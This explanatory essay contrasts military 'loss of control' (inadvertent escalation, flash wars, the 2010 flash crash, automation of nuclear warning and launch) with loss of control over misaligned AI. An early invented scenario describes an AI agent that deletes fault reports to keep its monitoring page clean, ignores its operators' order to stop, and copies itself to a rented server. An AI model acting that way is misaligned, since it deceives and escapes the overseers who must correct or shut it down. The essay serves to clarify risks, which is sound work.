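# Two Meanings of "Loss of Control" in Security Writing on AI: Military Escalation and Misaligned Systems

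## The two meanings, and where the older one came from

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) and security use "loss of control" for two different dangers. The first is that fighting starts or spreads because automated weapons and warning systems act faster than the people responsible for them, or because those people have given the machines too much authority or trust. The second is that people can no longer correct, contain or switch off an AI system, and it keeps pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The first idea is much older. Scholars of nuclear strategy developed it during the Cold War, with generals, radar stations and mobilisation timetables in mind, and by the 1980s it was an established part of their vocabulary.

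Two invented cases show how different the two dangers are. In the first, two states face each other across a disputed strait, and each has set its air defences to fire without waiting for an order. A surveillance drone strays over the line, and a battery on one side fires at it. The interceptor misses and flies on towards the other shore, where the software classes it as an attack and launches in reply. The first side's batteries treat those launches as an attack in turn. Ninety seconds later, people are dead on both shores, and neither duty officer has worked out what is on the screen. Every battery worked as designed, but the commanders and their governments have lost the ability to direct or stop their own use of force.

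Now suppose that a company gives an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) the job of keeping an online service running. Training has given the agent a slightly different goal, a clean record on the monitoring page, and it begins to delete fault reports. Its operators notice and tell it to stop, but by then it has copied itself to a rented server, where it carries on for weeks. The operators have lost control of the system. They face no enemy and are in no particular hurry, and a slower machine would have helped them little.

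The air-defence case is an example of *operational loss of control*, in which commanders or states can no longer direct or stop the use of force because automated systems act too fast or make errors, or because people delegate decisions to them or trust them too much. This can happen even when the system has no unintended goal. The runaway agent is an example of *misaligned-AI loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend.

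### Some terms

Escalation is the growth of a conflict in violence, area or stakes. It is inadvertent when the conflict grows beyond what either side intended because nobody foresaw how an act would affect the other side. If the air-defence exchange grew into general fighting, it would be a flash war, a war that automated systems start or enlarge by reacting to each other faster than people can intervene. Deterrence means keeping an opponent from doing something by the prospect of the consequences. Nuclear-armed rivals have strategic stability when neither has much incentive to strike first or to escalate in a crisis.

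A weapon has a human *in* the loop if a person must approve each action, and a human *on* the loop if it acts unless a person stops it. The batteries across the strait had at best a human on the loop, with too little time to intervene.

An AI system is aligned to the extent that what it pursues matches what its developers or users intend, and misaligned to the extent that it doesn't. A malfunction is a failure to do a task properly, for example because of a crash or a wrong reading. A misaligned system may have no malfunction and may be very good at what it does.

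### Lost control as a threat

Newcomers may find it odd that the strategists saw a use for losing control. The economist Schelling (1980) devoted a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, to "the threat that leaves something to chance." A government that threatens nuclear war also threatens to ruin itself, so its opponent has reason to doubt that it would go through with it. The standard remedy is commitment, which means arranging things so that the government would have to act. American troops in Europe served as a "trip wire" because an attack on them would bring the United States into the war whether or not it still wanted to fight. Saying only that one *may* act looks like a weaker threat, because the government still has a choice, and its opponent can guess how it would choose when facing its own destruction.

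Schelling's exception is the case where the threatener does not wholly have the choice. War might come through a false alarm, a mechanical failure, panic, or one side's misreading of the other, and these are more likely when forces are on alert and each side fears that the other will strike first. An aggressor who provokes a crisis therefore risks war even if nobody decides to fight. Schelling pointed out that such a threat can exist whether or not the threatener realises it. The threat keeps its force even when a crisis passes quietly, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe.

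Schelling then asked what happens if a state creates such a risk on purpose. The threat "Row, or I'll tip the boat over" is hard to believe, but rocking the boat is much more persuasive if it really might tip. He suggested that a 1 per cent risk of enormous disaster for each week of defiance is roughly like steady weekly damage worth 1 per cent of the disaster. If war would do a side damage *D* and the weekly chance of it is *p*, the expected damage from each week of holding out is *pD*. The chance of a catastrophe within *n* weeks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which at 1 per cent a week comes to about 10 per cent after ten weeks and about 41 per cent after a year. Both sides share this risk, and it is tolerable as a bargaining tool only while the cumulative risk stays low, so Schelling required that the opponent be able to comply fairly soon.

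In the purest version in the chapter, Schelling imagined a small black box containing a roulette wheel and a device that would unquestionably provoke total war. The wheel spins once a day, with a known probability of setting off the device, until the Russians meet the owner's demands, and the owner can demonstrate that he cannot stop it. Schelling added in a footnote that the tactic may be less risky the more automatic the mechanism is, since an opponent facing a true automaton has less reason to hold out to test the owner's nerve.

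The box resembles a runaway AI system in that nobody can switch it off, but it has no aim that its owner did not give it. He built it to be unstoppable because that makes it useful to him. In Schelling's account, a government deliberately gives up some control in order to frighten someone else. He described the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper on the way down, where a person may slip despite his best efforts and drag his adversary with him. Brinkmanship means deliberately stepping onto that slope. A limited war, he wrote, "can get out of hand by degrees", and at any moment those involved have some sense of how far out of hand it already is.

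Scholars still dispute how much this risk matters. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023) reviews several books sceptical of the view that nuclear weapons transformed world politics, and finds that even they reinforce the idea that inadvertent escalation acts as a brake on war between states that can destroy each other. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* presents a formal model in which conventional wars may accidentally become nuclear. It finds that this added danger can let a defender manage with smaller conventional forces when the purpose of those forces is to inflict losses on a challenger. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that coercion with conventional forces in a nuclear crisis succeeds when a state has a limited option that can win militarily while staying below certain thresholds, and a strong nuclear retaliatory force behind it. On this account, success depends largely on restraint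 and rather little on gambling with shared disaster. Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, classify crises by the incentive to use nuclear weapons first and the extent to which leaders can control escalation, and they expect different models to hold in different types of crisis. All these writers need the idea of control over escalation to make their arguments, including those who doubt that the risk of losing it gives a state much leverage.

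### Lost control as a route to war

Schelling was mainly interested in bargaining. A generation later, the political scientist Lebow (1988), in *Nuclear Crisis Management*, treated loss of control as a cause of war in its own right. He attributed the outbreak of the First World War to preemption, loss of control and miscalculated escalation, and argued that each was an equally serious threat to peace between the nuclear superpowers. "Loss of Control" is the title of one of the book's three chapters under the heading "Three Sequences to War".

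The terms used alongside "loss of control", pre-emption and miscalculation, help to clarify its meaning. A government that pre-empts strikes first because it expects to be attacked. A government that miscalculates acts deliberately but misjudges how the other side will respond. In both cases somebody chooses, however badly. Loss of control, in the ordinary sense of the words, covers the remaining cases, in which events and organisations carry the conflict forward and leaders' choices no longer govern it. Lebow also stressed the effect of fear on leaders. He found that stress had made national leaders behave erratically in past crises and had even paralysed some of them, and he expected a nuclear crisis to be worse because of the destruction at stake and the shortage of time.

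The year 1914 recurs in this literature because it seems to show that control can be lost without any breakdown. Bracken wrote in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* that in the summer of 1914 "everything functioned the way it was supposed to". The armies of Europe had spent a decade building mobilisation plans that interlocked. Once one country mobilised, the thousands of orders that followed set off alerts elsewhere, and these alerts worked like ratchets that could move Europe towards war but not back. Political leaders, in Bracken's words, "lost control of the tremendous momentum" that their armies had built up.

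Bracken thought that the nuclear forces of the United States and the Soviet Union had come to resemble those plans, but operated far faster. He called them tightly coupled, meaning that a disturbance in one part quickly spreads and grows through the rest. The two sides were also coupled to each other, because each watched the other's forces closely and took precautions against what it saw. In April 1978, two Soviet missile submarines moved unusually near the American east coast. The United States raised the alert at several bomber bases and later dispersed the aircraft, partly to show Moscow that it had noticed. The Soviet Union apparently detected the bombers' movements almost at once, and the submarines soon withdrew. The exchange ended there, at a time of low tension. Bracken argued that in a crisis it could repeat and escalate, since a dispersing bomber force looks very much like one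 preparing to attack.

He accepted the official assurance that a human was always in the decision loop, and he thought layers of checks had made war through any single fault less likely over the previous twenty-five years. He worried about several events happening at once during a crisis, when an alert had already removed some of those checks. So even in the Cold War, a specialist could accept that a person approved every step and still fear that nobody would control the overall course of events. This fear was about humans and machines together, and it didn't depend on a machine having aims of its own.

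Posen (1982), in *Inadvertent Nuclear War*, warned that a large conventional war could drive decision-makers "toward decisions they neither intend nor wish to make". Posen (1992), in *Inadvertent Escalation*, developed the argument through a study of the military competition in Europe during the 1980s. He argued that nuclear escalation could arise naturally from fighting on land, at sea or in the air, without a mindless accident or any preference for it. For example, a navy that hunts enemy submarines to protect its convoys may sink some that carry nuclear missiles. The enemy, seeing its deterrent shrink, may then wonder whether to use what is left. Posen calls such escalation "inadvertent", although leaders still make the final decisions. His case differs slightly from Lebow's because these leaders have lost control over how their own campaign affects the other side's calculations.

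Historians still use the phrase this way. Glaeser (2025), in *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, studies the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 partly as a case of "political loss of control over militaries". Moving units from peacetime routine into the field quickly gave both Kennedy and Khrushchev serious trouble commanding them, yet each assumed the other still controlled his own forces. A local commander's act could therefore look to the other side like a move ordered from the top, and prompt a matching response. In Glaeser's account, this false belief was as dangerous as the loose command, because a leader who knew how little the other controlled would have had less reason to see a strategy in every incident.

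### Always and never

Alongside this literature on crises, there is a more technical one on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 consists of the sensors, links, people and procedures that a state uses to receive warning of a nuclear attack and to authorise and use its own weapons. The literature's central problem is the always/never dilemma, a term coined by the political scientist Peter Feaver. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, by Feaver and Geers, explains that political authorities demand that the weapons always be available, even after a surprise attack, and that nobody ever use them by accident or without proper authority. Measures that serve one demand tend to harm the other. For example, a lock that stops a rogue officer may also stop a loyal one when contact with the capital is lost. Feaver and Geers add a third demand, unusually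 strict civilian control, which makes the problem a trilemma.

Narang (2020) defines the terms specialists use to describe the balance. Positive control is the assurance that the weapons will work when the state wants to use them, and negative control is the assurance that they will not go off otherwise. An assertive system keeps the decision to use them with the central leadership, while a delegative system lets it pass to lower-level commanders. Narang notes that some states may change their posture during a crisis, which would affect the risk of deliberate, inadvertent and unauthorised use. Arceneaux is more definite, arguing that states which delegate the ability to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis put strategic stability at risk.

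A 1957 directive authorised the American armed forces to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances when there was no time for the president to decide. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven senior commanders held some such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. The case for delegating this authority was strongest in air defence, where a weapon is useful only for a very short time and would explode mainly over American and Canadian territory. But a commander who could act without the president could also make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone below him. General Curtis LeMay, who led the bomber force, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off.

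This is the closest the older literature comes to the misaligned machine. It deals with an agent that holds real power, receives instructions in advance for situations nobody can fully foresee, and may have different purposes from the people instructing it. But the agent is an officer, so the safeguards are suited to officers, such as careful selection, training and clear orders. For Feaver and Geers, the arrangement ultimately depends on the integrity of the commanders.

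### What official documents mean by the phrase

Scholars of crises do not own the words. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, went looking for a definition of loss of control that AI policy could borrow from fields with a longer history of accidents. They found no agreement between sectors and often none within one. In defence documents alone the phrase can refer to

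- an adversary gaining control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon,
- the loss, theft or compromise of information,
- mishaps and near-mishaps in air combat,
- interference with command and control.

The phrase has equally varied meanings in other sectors. In aviation, loss of control can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path or that a remote pilot can no longer command a drone. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction, as at Chernobyl, or the misplacing of a radioactive source. In cybersecurity, it covers unauthorised access to personal data, and in car safety, it covers skidding.

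None of the four defence uses quite matches Lebow's. Interference with command comes closest, but there an enemy causes the loss of control, whereas in 1914 the armies themselves did. An officer who met the phrase in departmental manuals might well think first of a stolen weapon or an aircraft in a spin. The crisis meaning belongs to the academic study of strategy, and how readily people think of it must depend on which of these bodies of writing they have read.

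Stix and colleagues concluded that the older uses were of limited help, because other sectors had not seriously considered an AI system that itself causes the loss of control. They reviewed 130 works on the implications of future AI, and most did not contain the phrase, which suggests that the AI use is recent. The works contained forty scenarios that fitted at least one of four current definitions, and twelve were concrete enough for the researchers to estimate the economic damage. One of the twelve ended in large-scale war. A reader cannot tell from that outcome alone which danger a writer has in mind, since a war might be caused by a misaligned system or by two air defences that react too hastily.

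### How a strategist hears it

Someone trained on Schelling, Lebow and Posen can therefore easily read "AI could lead to a loss of control" as a claim about military crises. In that training, loss of control means that leaders lose control of a crisis, or of their own forces during one, and they fear a war that neither side wanted. Warning and communications systems can already rush or mislead people, and AI is easily understood as a faster, less transparent version of the same equipment. On this reading, an AI system is a tool with no goals of its own, which people may trust too much or stop trusting at the worst moment.

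The remedies readers think of depend on which meaning of "loss of control" they have in mind. Someone who pictures a military crisis will think of hotlines, slower alert procedures and a person in the loop for every launch. These would do little about an AI agent that has copied itself to a rented server, but a reader thinking only of a crisis may see no reason to ask for anything else.

All this makes the crisis reading likely among such people, but it does not show that any particular one of them adopted it. Much depends on the wording. A strategist is unlikely to think of 1914 if a survey question describes AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, but could easily do so if the question says only "loss of control".

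## Flash wars: escalation faster than people can stop it

The ninety-second exchange across the strait was an invented example of a flash war, in which automated systems react to each other too fast for people to step in. The term comes from "flash crash", the usual name for the collapse and rebound of American share prices on the afternoon of 6 May 2010.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre used the crash as a warning about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. He had earlier led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on such weapons. His book *Army of None* (2018) has a part titled "Flash War", which opens with the chapter "An Arms Race in Speed".

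Others soon used the term more loosely. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, began an article with a fictional flash war in which American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange. Neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons, and afterwards nobody, including the leaders, is quite sure what caused the war. The story is close to Bracken's fear that a person might approve every step while nobody controlled the whole process. In the stricter sense, a flash war escalates because machines react to each other faster than people can intervene. By the time the Washington think tank CSIS published *Algorithmic Stability*, flash wars had become a standard item in lists of the risks of military AI.

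### The crash of 6 May 2010

Investors in the American market were already uneasy that day because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm set a program to sell $4.1 billion worth of E-Mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. There were 75,000 contracts to sell. Scharre notes that such a sale would normally take several hours, and that the firm could have told the program to take account of price and time but did not. The sale was finished within about twenty minutes.

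High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, were among those who bought the first contracts. They also traded rapidly among themselves, which added to the trading volume. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the selling program responded to higher volume by placing even more sell orders.

The staffs of the two American market regulators published their explanation in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010). According to a passage quoted by Mother Jones (2010), the program sold about 35,000 contracts in the thirteen minutes to 2:45. In the same period, "fundamental" sellers, roughly those who were not just trading for a quick resale, sold a net 80,000 contracts or more, while fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange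 paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The pause began exactly when the contract reached its lowest price of the day, and traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during it but could not complete any (IFM, 2011). Buyers came back, and prices steadied when trading resumed.

Nobody had switched off the selling program. It kept selling until 2:51, by which time the market was rising, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Meanwhile, the trouble had spread to individual shares. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, and about $1 trillion of market value had briefly disappeared. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reported that the index recovered to end the day 348 points down.

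The Dow's fall in the 2010 flash crash was somewhat less sudden than military writers suggest. Scharre writes that the Dow lost nearly 10 per cent "in a matter of minutes". But a *New York Times* article quoted in Truthdig's *The Sale That Dropped 600 Points* put the loss in those minutes at more than 600 points, and the regulators' slides (SEC and CFTC, 2010) describe an existing decline that accelerated.

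The causes are still in dispute. The regulators blamed the one large sale and found no manipulation, but in 2015 the US Justice Department indicted a London trader for manipulating the market with his own algorithms. Scharre thinks several factors probably combined. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded in *The Flash Crash* (2010) that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of everyone else. In a later version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues found from transaction records that the most active of these traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. This is probably the most useful finding for the comparison with war, because programs that had neither broken down nor acquired a new purpose made matters worse by continuing to do their usual job as prices fell.

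### Control as a matter of time

Scharre's 2016 report defines a loss of effective control as an autonomous system no longer behaving as its operator intends. In his account, control requires the operator to be able to predict how the system will behave in a given place, including where it will fail, and to correct it when it does. The possible damage depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the failure lasts before somebody corrects it. Even a human on the loop can't correct a failure immediately, because messages take time to travel and people take time to work out that something is wrong. Scharre compares the humans who supervise high-speed trading to an inattentive driver in a self-driving car on a motorway, who has a steering wheel but is really a passenger.

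Scharre's definition of lost control is wide enough to cover a hacked missile, a software fault and even the runaway agent that deleted fault reports. But his report is about systems that "will do precisely what they are programmed to do", and their rigidity worries him. He mentions machines with general intelligence only in a footnote, where he writes that they could bring other and potentially more serious problems, and refers readers to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. So in 2016 Scharre, an author central to the idea of flash war, distinguished between the two dangers.

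An opponent makes a system's behavior harder to predict and correct. Rival forces don't show each other their software, so neither can test how the two systems will behave together. Making a system more predictable is only a partial solution, since an enemy can learn its patterns and exploit them. Stock exchanges can halt trading, but in war, Scharre wrote, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'", a point he repeated in Foreign Policy (2018).

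### How an exchange runs away

In a flash war, a sensor picks up an object or an explosion, and software classifies it. A rule that people wrote beforehand determines the response. The rival's sensors detect that response, and the rival's own rule triggers another, which restarts the cycle. To intervene, a person on either side has to notice the exchange, understand it, decide what to do and get an order through. If this takes longer than one cycle, the fighting continues before they can act.

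A hypothetical example shows how much the delay matters. Suppose each side responds with *r* times the force it has just received, and each response takes two seconds. If the exchange starts with one unit of force, the *n*th response has a strength of *r*^*n*. With *r* = 1.1, the 49th response is the first to exceed 100 units, 98 seconds after the exchange starts. With *r* = 0.9, the exchange dies out. The 44th response is below a hundredth of a unit, and the total force from both sides adds up to ten units, including the first.

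In the growing case, both systems work as designed. If an officer manages to stop the exchange after 30 seconds, each response has reached about 4 units. Responses reach 17 units after one minute and about 304 after two, if either side still has that much to fire.

The two sides need not follow the same rule, either. If one answers with 0.9 times the force it receives and the other with 1.2 times, each round trip multiplies the force by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and the force doubles about every 36 seconds. The first side always fires back with less than it received, so its engineers could test their system for years without finding anything aggressive. The escalation comes from the combination of the two systems, which neither side can examine alone.

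Real conflicts are messier because rules cap the size of a response, ammunition runs out, and no single unit can measure a conflict. The calculation is useful mainly for separating the growth of an exchange from its speed, which people often confuse. Slower machines would give officers more time, but an exchange with a multiplier above one would still grow. A pause would not stop the growth either if both systems restarted with the same rules. The five-second pause in Chicago helped because buyers returned during it.

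### A wargame with automated forces

In 2020, Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a study that used a wargame to examine conventional crises and conflicts. The players had forces that included AI and autonomous systems, and could choose how much autonomy to give those systems. The researchers report that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

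The players also changed the autonomy settings during the conflict to show resolve and commitment, much as Schelling described. Handing more of the decision to machines makes it harder for a player to hold back, and the opponent is supposed to notice. But RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence relies on, above all signals of de-escalation. If so, a government that increases autonomy as a threat may weaken its own means of ending the confrontation, whereas Schelling's bargainer wanted the danger to stop once the opponent complied.

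In the game, crewed systems seemed to deter better than uncrewed ones, although replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment to an ally. This suggests that the presence of people still matters as a signal, much as it did when American troops in Europe served as a trip wire.

A single wargame is weak evidence about real wars. Its designers decide how fast the machines act and what they can do, and the players know that nobody will die. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said that a good game raises questions about what has just happened and leads players to new insights. This game can do that. It shows that people with some control over their machines can still blunder into escalation because events move too fast, but it gives no estimate of how often they would. The researchers called their report exploratory and recommended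 games with more scenarios. Some newer games replace the human players with AI, as League and Dawson did in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), but these examine what the models choose to do more than how fast weapons react.

### Fear of speed

Fear of a flash war can make a crisis more dangerous even if one never happens. Horowitz (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that armed forces want AI partly so that they can act before an opponent has finished deciding. The opponent may then fear losing a conventional war so quickly that its leaders have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. To guard against this, it may plan to launch on warning, before incoming missiles land, or authorise lower commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Haste also pushes people towards intuitive judgement. In this account, people give up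 control beforehand because they are afraid of being too slow.

Horowitz gives almost as much space to the opposing case, which is that many of the alarming predictions assume armed forces will act against their own interests. Militaries want weapons that work, and leaders dislike arrangements that limit their options. Software that recognises a launch sooner could give a decision-maker more time. Nuclear-armed states already plan for conventional wars that go badly, so a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence.

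He thinks the evidence can't yet settle the matter, because armed forces have only begun to bring AI into the nuclear field. He predicts that states confident in their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, will have little reason to accept the dangers of machine speed. States that feel vulnerable may be more tempted, and he names North Korea and possibly Pakistan as examples. If he is right, we can infer little from American or British caution about the places where the risk would be greatest.

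Scharre puts more weight on competition. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, he described an arms race in speed, in which each side automates because it fears the other will. He recalled Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, asking what the United States should do if its competitors' machines make bad decisions but make them faster. Scharre imagines a future in which swarms of thousands of drones fight along a whole front and human commanders are like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general instructions but not to intervene in real time.

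He expects this to take several decades. Navies have had automated defences against missiles since at least the 1980s but have rarely used the automatic modes in conflicts, and people still fly most of the drones in Ukraine by remote control. He also told Rodriguez that "arms race" is the wrong term for American and Chinese military spending on AI, since one estimate put it at about 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. So the incentive he describes has not yet had much effect. Both he and Horowitz regard armed forces as cautious about new technology. They differ mainly over how long that caution would last if a less cautious rival started winning, which cannot be determined from peacetime evidence.

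### Objections, and a slower route to war

Many weapons are too slow for a flash war, because missiles have to fly and ships have to sail however quickly a computer gives the order. If each response in the made-up calculation took twenty minutes instead of two seconds, the 49 exchanges would last more than sixteen hours, and governments would have time to speak to each other. A government has some reason to respond before a missile lands if the missile might destroy its means of responding, but otherwise it can wait and check. More sensors, and software that compares their readings, could expose a false alarm sooner. The danger is therefore greatest where attacks arrive almost as fast as a system can decide on them, as with short-range air defences, laser weapons and cyber operations. Scharre expects cyber warfare to change fastest, because it already moves at machine speed and does not wait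 for supplies or transport.

*AI and Autonomy in War*, from CNA, another American defence research organisation, was sceptical of the common fears in general. It argued that they are out of step with the technology or ignore how armed forces use such systems, as one part of a longer process with other checks. It judged the real risk to be low, but described that risk in terms of outcomes such as civilian casualties and attacks on friendly forces. A process can limit both without showing how two opposing systems will behave when they meet.

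States could also build pauses into autonomous weapons. In *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose a military version of the circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. An international treaty would require every autonomous weapon to contain one. If a measure of escalation rose too quickly, perhaps because of a jump in the number of combatants or the variety of weapons, the breakers would pause or scale back attacks on both sides. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

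The paper acknowledges the main difficulty: an exchange controls its own circuit breaker, but no comparable body controls a battlefield. An aggressor might also take what it wanted while staying just below the threshold. The paper replies that the measure could account for subtler aggression, and that a short-term tactical defeat may be better than a wider war. A defender would find this hard to accept without a way to check that the enemy's weapons had stopped too. Even in finance, the length of the pause is a matter of judgement. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the regulators' advisers thought the five-second halt had worked well in 2010 but might be too short if important news broke.

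The comparison with markets has another weakness. Trading programs all see the same public prices, while soldiers have to act on partial and often false information. The Dow also regained about two-thirds of its loss by the end of the day, but deaths in war can't be reversed. Brown, Gould and Hamilton use this contrast to argue that war is the more dangerous setting, since a crash happened even in a regulated market with fairly predictable programs. This is a reasonable argument about consequences, but it doesn't show that a flash war is likely, because most weapons can't respond the way a trading program can. The 2010 crash shows that programs can together produce a result that none of their owners wanted, but estimating the probability of a military version requires evidence about weapons and the rules that govern them.

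People who worry about flash wars can reasonably answer the argument about slow missiles by pointing out that the fast exchange need not be the whole war. Suppose that two states' automated cyber defences attack each other's networks for a few minutes, and the attacks spread into computers that also serve one side's nuclear forces. That side's leaders may read this as preparation for a first strike and raise the alert level. The other side sees their bombers dispersing, and over the next two days people make every decision that leads to war. Horowitz concedes that his more reassuring argument becomes less certain where nuclear and conventional forces share command systems. Posen found the same pattern in the sinking of submarines, except that here nobody ordered the first attack.

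Much would then depend on whether each government knew that machines had started the exchange. Horowitz suggests an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which states would share information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning. The agreement could not stop a two-second cycle, but it might help leaders avoid the mistake that Glaeser found in Kennedy and Khrushchev, who each believed the other fully controlled his forces.

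## Automating nuclear warning, command and launch

If a conventional war threatened to turn nuclear, each government would depend on its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system to warn of incoming missiles and transmit its orders. The American system has grown piece by piece since the 1950s, when the United States and Canada built 57 radar stations around the Arctic to watch for Soviet bombers. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites an estimate that it comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. It has used computers almost from the start. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes an early air-defence system that linked the centres controlling fighters and anti-aircraft missiles through one of the first computer networks.

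*Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) quotes a Defense Department statement that one purpose of the NC3 system is to prevent "the loss of control, theft, or unauthorized use" of American nuclear weapons. In that statement, as in some other defence documents, "loss of control" seems to be about who holds a weapon.

### From detection to launch

Satellites with infrared sensors detect a missile's heat within minutes of launch, and ground radars then track it through the middle of its flight. A missile from Russia can reach the United States in under half an hour. Software compares the signals with preset thresholds and raises an alert automatically, but Saltini and colleagues explain that the American system does so only if two independent kinds of sensor detect the threat. Machine learning could combine data from more sensors more quickly and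 help tell warheads from decoys. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, already has a tool called Pathfinder that merges data from more than 300 sensors, according to Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. Errors in warning could start a war over a false alarm or leave a country unable to retaliate against a real attack.

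Merging data may also weaken the two-sensor rule. Suppose each of two sensor systems has a 1-in-1,000 chance of giving a false alarm in some period. If their faults are unrelated, the chance that both give one is one in a million. If both feed the same software, and that software has a 1-in-10,000 chance of falsely indicating an attack that appears to come from both, the chance of a "confirmed" false alarm rises to about 101 in a million. That is roughly a hundred times higher, even though the sensors are as reliable as before. Operators would need some way to see each sensor's data as it was before the software combined it.

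The next step is assessment. Computers calculate where each missile is heading and when it will arrive, and check the tracks against intelligence databases to judge whether the alarm is genuine. People verify the results, but they have so little time that ready-made software does much of the arithmetic and flags what is urgent. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was at about this stage in 1983 when he decided that a warning of American missiles was false. AI could widen the check by looking for other signs of an attack, such as troop movements or changes in diplomatic messages. But Mishra and Reiner list scarce military training data among the obstacles, and nobody has data from a real nuclear exchange. If assessment fails, a false alarm is presented to the leader as a confirmed attack.

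Software at NORAD and at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the country's nuclear forces, already presents leaders with options and their likely consequences. The Atlantic Council's *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2024) notes that the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review names "adaptive nuclear planning" as one of NC3's five functions. With AI, planners could keep generating and re-ranking strike options as intelligence came in, whereas older planning relied on fixed routes and schedules. A fault in this process might be harder to notice than a false alarm, because a second radar cannot show that the best option is missing from the list. A president with ten minutes to decide is also unlikely to ask why the list omits the option of waiting.

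The decision to launch requires the president's explicit authorisation, according to the US Department of Defense. Harvey describes a conference at which senior advisers give the president what is needed to assess the attack and choose a response in time. Machines supply the displays and secure lines, and the United States has pledged to keep a human in the loop. An AI system could summarise the evidence or recommend a choice. If it made the choice, no person at this step could judge that the apparent attack makes no political sense or that retaliation would achieve nothing.

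Once the president has decided, software composes a coded message that the forces can recognise as genuine. Very-low-frequency transmitters send it to submerged submarines, and aircraft can relay it if an attack has destroyed the ground stations. AI could find routes around damaged or jammed links faster than people can. A broken link could keep the order from arriving. General Anthony Cotton, as head of STRATCOM, said that forces must also "know when to stop", and a broken link could keep that message from them too.

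Finally, crews in silos, submarines and bombers carry out the order. A state could automate this step with quite simple equipment, but it would lose the last people able to question or refuse the order.

It is hard to establish how much modern AI is already in this chain. Mishra and Reiner describe the tools in use as narrow, meaning that each does one bounded task, and say that planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they can follow and verify. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI has begun. They point to STRATCOM's 2025 posture statement, which for the first time had a section on AI and NC3, and to agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic work with the American nuclear weapons laboratories. This evidence shows official interest, but a laboratory can test a language model without putting it into the warning system.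 Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that much of the subject is secret and that they have had to infer some of it from incomplete evidence. For example, they expect a naval data link to incorporate AI, although its manufacturer does not mention AI.

### Three ways of handing over control

People often confuse the use of AI for warning and advice with launch authority delegated in advance and with automatic launch. When AI is used only for warning and advice, a leader still decides whether to launch, though perhaps on bad information. Under advance delegation, another person makes that decision if certain conditions arise. In a fully automatic system, a rule written beforehand determines whether the missiles are launched, and nobody decides at the time.

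The American arrangements that Feaver and Geers studied show that delegation does not require a computer. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) wrote that American commanders could order retaliation if they had lost contact with national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He dated such arrangements from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s and presumed they were still in force. He added that the American and Russian militaries each held all the codes needed for an all-out attack. If so, no lock would have stopped American officers from launching an attack on their own, and the president's sole authority depended on their obeying the rules.

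Proposals for automation can be vague about whether they mean warning, command or launch. In Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", because its leaders might have too little time to respond to an attack. Five years later, in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, they described the same proposal as an AI-enabled nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system. The first phrase suggests that a machine would order retaliation, while the second could mean little more than better warning software. A critic in War on the Rocks took the 2019 article to mean autonomous command and control, and called that "a recipe for disaster". The distinction matters because an objection to automatic launch may not apply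 to software that merges radar data faster.

### The Soviet "Dead Hand"

The best-known approach to automatic launch is the Soviet system Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand". Blair, then at the Brookings Institution, described it publicly in 1993 after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated it. American officials corroborated key details. In his account it worked like this:

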